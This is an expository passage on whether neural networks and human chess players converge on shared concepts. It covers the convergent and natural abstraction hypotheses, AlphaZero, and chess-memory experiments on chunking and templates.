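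Philosophers have questioned whether similarity between networks' representations shows that they reflect reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models of text, images and other data share structure, but finds the claim that they are converging on an underlying reality unmotivated and unclear. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem, an old problem about what a representation refers to. If an internal state occurs whenever an animal sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow at dusk, it is unclear whether the state means "horse" or "horse or cow at dusk". Finding the same state in two networks doesn't resolve this, since both could make the same mistake. The paper suggests studying what representations do in a task, much as patching experiments do in chess networks.

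### Convergence under similar pressures

The convergent abstraction hypothesis is a more modest alternative to the natural abstraction hypothesis, based on an analogy with convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to swim fast without wasting energy, though their ancestors were very different. They also share a backbone, which evolved only once. Squid, which have no backbone, hunt in the same water but look nothing like sharks.

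Applied to learning, the hypothesis is that systems develop similar concepts when they have similar data, aims and constraints. Nearly all of them need to save memory, and tracking an apple as one object with a position and a speed takes far less memory than tracking its atoms. A proponent would therefore expect many learners to have the concept of an object. They would expect other concepts to depend on a system's senses, design or training, so learners that differ in these might not share them.

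Proponents of the hypothesis point to image classifiers. A standard classifier agrees with people about ordinary photographs, but a change that people barely notice can make it label an apple as a toaster. Researchers made classifiers more robust by training them to give consistent answers for the same picture at several resolutions. Changes that still fooled these classifiers often made sense to people, such as adding a dark outline to a cloud so that it resembled a snowy mountain. The classifiers' human-like concept of a mountain seems to have depended on the design choice to use several resolutions.

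A defender of natural abstractions can reply that this detail reflects the world. Objects look smaller from further away, so any system that moves around has to recognise them at different scales. Similarly, flying animals evolved wings independently because physics limits the ways to fly, so their convergence is evidence about physics as well as evolution.

This works well for pressures that every capable learner faces, but less well for those that come from a particular body or training method. Current comparisons mostly involve networks with similar training, so they support the modest hypothesis more directly. The difference matters for a concept such as goodness, because an AI system's version might agree with the human one in ordinary cases but diverge once the system searches hard for actions that satisfy its version.

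### The human-scale record of the world

Some critics think that present systems are converging on a human-scale record of the world rather than on reality itself, and they don't expect more data to change this. More photographs, scans and texts would broaden the record, but it would still cover only what people chose to measure.

The critics also question whether more data would lead to one set of concepts. Physicists use different theories at different scales, and concepts from one theory don't always translate exactly into another. Newton's "mass" and the masses in Einstein's theory agree numerically in many situations, but they play different roles. A learner with data from every scale might end up with several sets of concepts, each useful within its own range.

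The best reply is that people don't control what their instruments record. A telescope reflects human choices, but it can still reveal something that contradicts every existing theory. A patchwork could also be natural in the relevant sense if different learners found the same patches. For many purposes, agreement at the human scale is enough, since people mostly give instructions about things of roughly their own size. The critics accept that convergence may be common at that scale. Their argument is stronger against predictions about systems that gather their own data far outside that scale.

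### What AlphaZero adds

AlphaZero helps separate these explanations, since it can't have copied its concepts from people. Huh and colleagues' argument doesn't predict those concepts, because it covers only systems that perform many tasks. They think a specialised system might find shortcuts that have little to do with the concepts other systems use.

But AlphaZero started with chess already divided into concepts. Its input specifies which piece stands on which square, and people wrote the rules for how each piece moves, so the network never had to discover from raw images that a knight is one object or that a move separates one position from the next. Chess also has a small, fixed board and no hidden information, unlike most settings where people form concepts.

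AlphaZero and human players also share the aim of winning. The convergent abstraction hypothesis predicts agreement under these conditions, so finding agreement doesn't favour natural abstractions over this more modest account. A better test would keep the board and rules but change the aim, for example by training one network to win and another to get checkmated as quickly as possible, then comparing their features. If both used the same concepts of forks and pins, a shared aim couldn't be the reason. Researchers could also vary the rules or supply only pictures of the board.

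### Shared concepts, separate mechanisms

Even perfect agreement between networks would not show whether chess heuristics compress well, because nearest-neighbour scores and CKA compare the activations a computation produces and don't measure how long a description of that computation would be.

Suppose two chess networks each have a feature that is active exactly when a knight fork is available. One network might detect forks using 1,000 narrow rules about particular squares, and the other using 1,000 different rules. Their later layers might also use different but equally long sets of exceptions to weigh the fork against the king's safety. A researcher who had fully described the first network could also call the second network's feature "fork", but would still have to work out from scratch how the second network detects and uses forks.

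## Experiments on human chess players

Ruthenis's original chess player was a human grandmaster, so experiments on people are directly relevant. Psychologists have studied chess players since at least the 1920s, often by testing how well they remember positions. The results suggest that a master's skill rests on a very large collection of small, familiar patterns. Each pattern has a short description, but there are so many that a description of the whole collection is long. The experiments show much less about which information a master uses to choose a move.

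### Five seconds at the board

In 1938, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot covered a tournament in Amsterdam as a journalist. According to Chess Life (2018), he persuaded five of the eight competitors, including the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe, to take part in his experiments. He asked players to think aloud while they looked for a good move. This research became the book *Thought and Choice in Chess* (second edition, 1978).

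De Groot found that masters and weaker players did not differ greatly in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. Chase and Simon (1973) wrote in *Perception in Chess* that masters are good at coming up with the right moves to examine, while weaker players spend considerable time on bad ones. ChessBase, a chess software and news company, says De Groot's most startling finding was that grandmasters do most of the work of finding a good move in the first few seconds. This fits Ruthenis's view that heuristics can recommend moves without a planner working through the consequences.

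De Groot also showed players an unfamiliar position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Grandmasters and masters typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces on the right squares. Players just below master level placed about 72 percent correctly, and good amateurs about half.

Chase and Simon repeated this test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner, who each saw a board for five seconds. Some positions came from real games, and others were random arrangements of the same pieces.

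| Player | Middle game (24–26 pieces) | Endgame (12–15 pieces) | Random middle-game board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Strong amateur | 8 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Beginner | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The table gives the approximate number of pieces each player placed correctly on the first attempt. The master's advantage disappeared on random boards, so it can't come from better general memory.

The master also did worse than de Groot's masters had. Chase and Simon blame their choice of positions, some of which were in the middle of an exchange of pieces. On nine quieter positions, the master's score rose from 62 to 81 percent. But the beginner's score also rose, from 18 to 33 percent, so the quieter positions may have been easier for everyone.

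### A familiar group as one unit

Chase and Simon's explanation is chunking, in which a player stores a familiar group of pieces as a single unit, or chunk. Short-term memory has room for only a few chunks, so a master who remembers 20 or more pieces with room for about five chunks must store four or five pieces in each. They suggest that short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, which the player uses to retrieve the full pattern from long-term memory.

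To find the chunks, the researchers timed players as they put the pieces down, and assigned two pieces to the same chunk if the player placed them within two seconds of each other. Of the master's 77 chunks, 60 fell into a few familiar types: pawn chains, castled kings and clusters of pieces of the same colour. Pawn chains appeared in 47 of the chunks, although pawn concepts were among those that probes often failed to find in AlphaZero.

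The beginner grouped pieces by much the same relations as the master, such as being adjacent or defending each other. When the players copied a board in plain view, the beginner's frequencies for these relations had a correlation of 0.95 with the master's. This is mild evidence that learners of very different ability divide up a chessboard in similar ways, although it comes from only a few people.

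Replacing a group of pieces with a label is a form of compression. With 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, specifying one piece and its square takes about 9.6 bits. A white king on g1, pawns on f2, g2 and h2, and a knight on f3 therefore take about 48 bits. A player who knows 50,000 chunks, the usual estimate for a master, could specify this group with a label of 15.6 bits. A label for a pair of pieces would save less than 4 bits.

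The player must also store the patterns that the labels refer to. Writing out 50,000 chunks of five pieces each would take about 2.4 million bits, or 300 kilobytes. Describing a 25-piece position as five chunks saves about 160 bits, so the total savings would equal the size of the collection after about 15,000 positions. A master with 10,000 hours of practice has probably seen far more than that. This is only an analogy, because human short-term memory seems to be limited by the number of familiar items rather than the number of bits.

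### The small advantage on random boards

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reviewed 13 experiments and found that the strongest group recalled more than the weakest in 12 of them. If skill made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur less than 0.2 percent of the time. The exception was Chase and Simon's own experiment, which psychologists had long taken to show that expertise gives no advantage on meaningless material.

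Players rated 400 Elo points higher recall only about one more piece from a random board, compared with about five more from a board from a real game. Most of the individual experiments had too few players to detect such a small difference reliably. Gobet and Waters also found an effect of skill in *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, which tested 36 players on positions randomised in various ways.

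Gobet and Simon attribute stronger players' advantage on random boards to familiar pairs or trios of pieces that sometimes appear by chance, since a player who knows more patterns will recognise more of them. Their computer model learned chunks from real games, and it also did slightly better on random boards as it learned more chunks. Guessing doesn't seem to explain the advantage, since masters placed no more pieces on wrong squares than weaker players did.

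### How many patterns a master knows

The psychologist Dennis Holding thought the 1973 estimate of 50,000 chunks was too high. He suggested that one chunk could represent the same arrangement in either colour, which would halve the number, and that a chunk could also apply to different parts of the board. In his view, a master might know a general pattern, such as "a bishop attacks a knight that a pawn defends", without needing a separate chunk for every set of squares.

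If chunks recorded only the attacks and defences between pieces, and not their squares, one general chunk could replace many specific ones, giving better compression. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, tested this idea by showing mirror images of positions to 25 players. Reflecting a board from left to right moves a king from g1 to b1 but preserves every attack and defence, so it would not affect recall if chunks recorded only these relations.

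Masters' recall fell from 77 to 63 percent, and strong amateurs' recall fell from 35 to 28 percent. The average drop across all players was 10.3 percentage points. A computer model that stored every chunk with its exact squares had a similar drop of 11.4 points.

The result counts against chunks that ignore location entirely, but Gobet and Simon allow that players might also use general patterns, which might take longer to apply and so be at a disadvantage in a five-second test. The experiment also provides little evidence about colour. Exchanging White's and Black's arrangements did not reliably change people's recall, but it lowered the model's by only about two points, and an effect that small would have been hard to detect in people.

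Other experiments by the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma suggest that players recognise chunks locally. As Gobet and Simon report, he combined quarters of four different games into one board, leaving each quarter in its original place. Players recalled these boards about as well as real positions. When he swapped two quarters of a single position, players recalled the moved quarters worse than random boards. Recognising a pattern in one corner seems to depend on which squares it occupies but not much on the rest of the board. This is the best evidence here for selective input in people, though it concerns recognising patterns rather than choosing moves.

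The number of chunks that chess masters know remains very uncertain. In *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, Gobet and Simon matched players at three levels with models that had learned 500, 10,000 and 300,000 chunks. The largest figure, for masters, is six times the traditional estimate. They chose these sizes to fit the players' recall after five seconds, and acknowledge that they have no strong independent evidence of how many chunks a master knows. An analysis of 76,562 games from 2008 suggests that masters have also memorised about 100,000 opening moves.

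On any of these estimates, a master knows a large number of small patterns. At five pieces per chunk, even 300,000 chunks would take less than 2 megabytes, far less than the 270 megabytes of the grandmaster-level network described earlier. But that figure covers only where the pieces stand. To play chess, a master also has to know which moves to consider in each pattern and when to reject them, and nobody has measured how much information that adds.

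### Templates with blanks to fill in

Chess masters can still recall a position after doing another task, and they can recall several boards shown one after another. Small chunks alone don't explain this, so Gobet and Simon (1996) proposed in *Templates in chess memory* that some chunks grow into templates. A template has a fixed core of about a dozen pieces, usually from a familiar opening, and slots for details that vary from game to game.

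One template that Gobet and Simon's model learned has a core of 13 pieces, including a white bishop on e3 and a black one on g7. Its slots record details such as where White's rook stands. The model can fill a slot in a quarter of a second but takes eight seconds to learn a new chunk. Gobet and Simon expect masters to know several thousand templates.

A template resembles a short rule with a list of exceptions. If a master knew 5,000 templates, a label of about 12 bits would specify 13 pieces that would otherwise take about 125 bits. Recording the rook's square would then take at most 6 more bits. A template saves more bits than an ordinary chunk, but learning one might take hours.

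In *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, the model with 300,000 chunks replaced 84 percent of the pieces after a ten-second view, but only 64.5 percent when Gobet and Simon disabled its slots. Human masters scored between about 85 percent and more than 96 percent. The slots help the model match human scores, but a different mechanism in the brain could produce the same results. The mirror experiment only weakly supported the more specific prediction that players would recall larger chunks from normal positions than from altered ones.

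The theory is still debated. *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* (2015) describes the role of chunks and their relation to playing strength as unsettled. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* covers later research in which experts with more chess knowledge and experience remembered positions better. This raises the question of whether experts acquire their advantage just by seeing patterns many times, as the template model does.

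### How specific the skill is

If a chess player's heuristics work only with chess information, they should be of little use elsewhere. Most of the evidence that Gobet and Simon review in their paper on random positions supports this. A 1927 study found that leading masters did better than other people on tests that used chess material, but not on other tests. The few later studies found no general cognitive advantage for chess players, and no link between general ability and playing strength. One exception was Y.P., a strong player with an extraordinary memory.

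Comparing masters with non-players can't show what learning chess does, because the two groups may have differed before anyone learned the game. A training study can avoid this problem by assigning people to chess lessons at random. But children who take chess lessons also get extra attention and something new to do, and either might improve their schoolwork, so the comparison group should get an equally engaging activity that doesn't involve chess.

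Even a well-controlled study would provide only indirect evidence about selective input. A heuristic that used everything a player knew, including the opponent's mood, but produced only chess moves would be just as useless outside chess as one that used only the board position.

### Remembering a board and choosing a move

Recalling a position is a different task from playing it. Chase and Simon's players did not know whose turn it was, which a player has to know before choosing a move. *In search of templates* describes two people who knew almost nothing about chess and trained for fifteen sessions to memorise positions, without learning to play. Their recall improved and their chunks grew.

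According to *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving*, templates help players look ahead by letting them store information quickly and search among familiar types of position as well as individual moves. In the chunking account, recognising a pattern can also remind a player what it means for the game. A pattern linked to a move in this way would closely resemble one of Ruthenis's heuristics. But Gobet and Simon point out that many different patterns might call for the same response, such as an attack on the king, and that recall experiments can't reveal these links.

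Tracking players' eyes doesn't solve the problem. Chase and Simon explain that eye movements show roughly where someone is looking, but not what information they take in. A player might look at a distant pawn and ignore it, or notice a rook without looking straight at it.

These experiments also don't test how players think about their opponents. Even the grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero's puzzles, who did have to choose moves, weren't playing against anyone. Maia-3 predicts moves better when it is given earlier positions, but those positions may reveal a player's own plans without showing whether the player was thinking about the opponent.

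A direct experiment would give strong players the same position and tell some they are facing a beginner and others a grandmaster. If the two groups chose different moves, information from outside the board must have affected the choice. The experimenter could hold the players' forecast fixed, as in the test proposed for language models, by telling both groups exactly what the opponent would play next.
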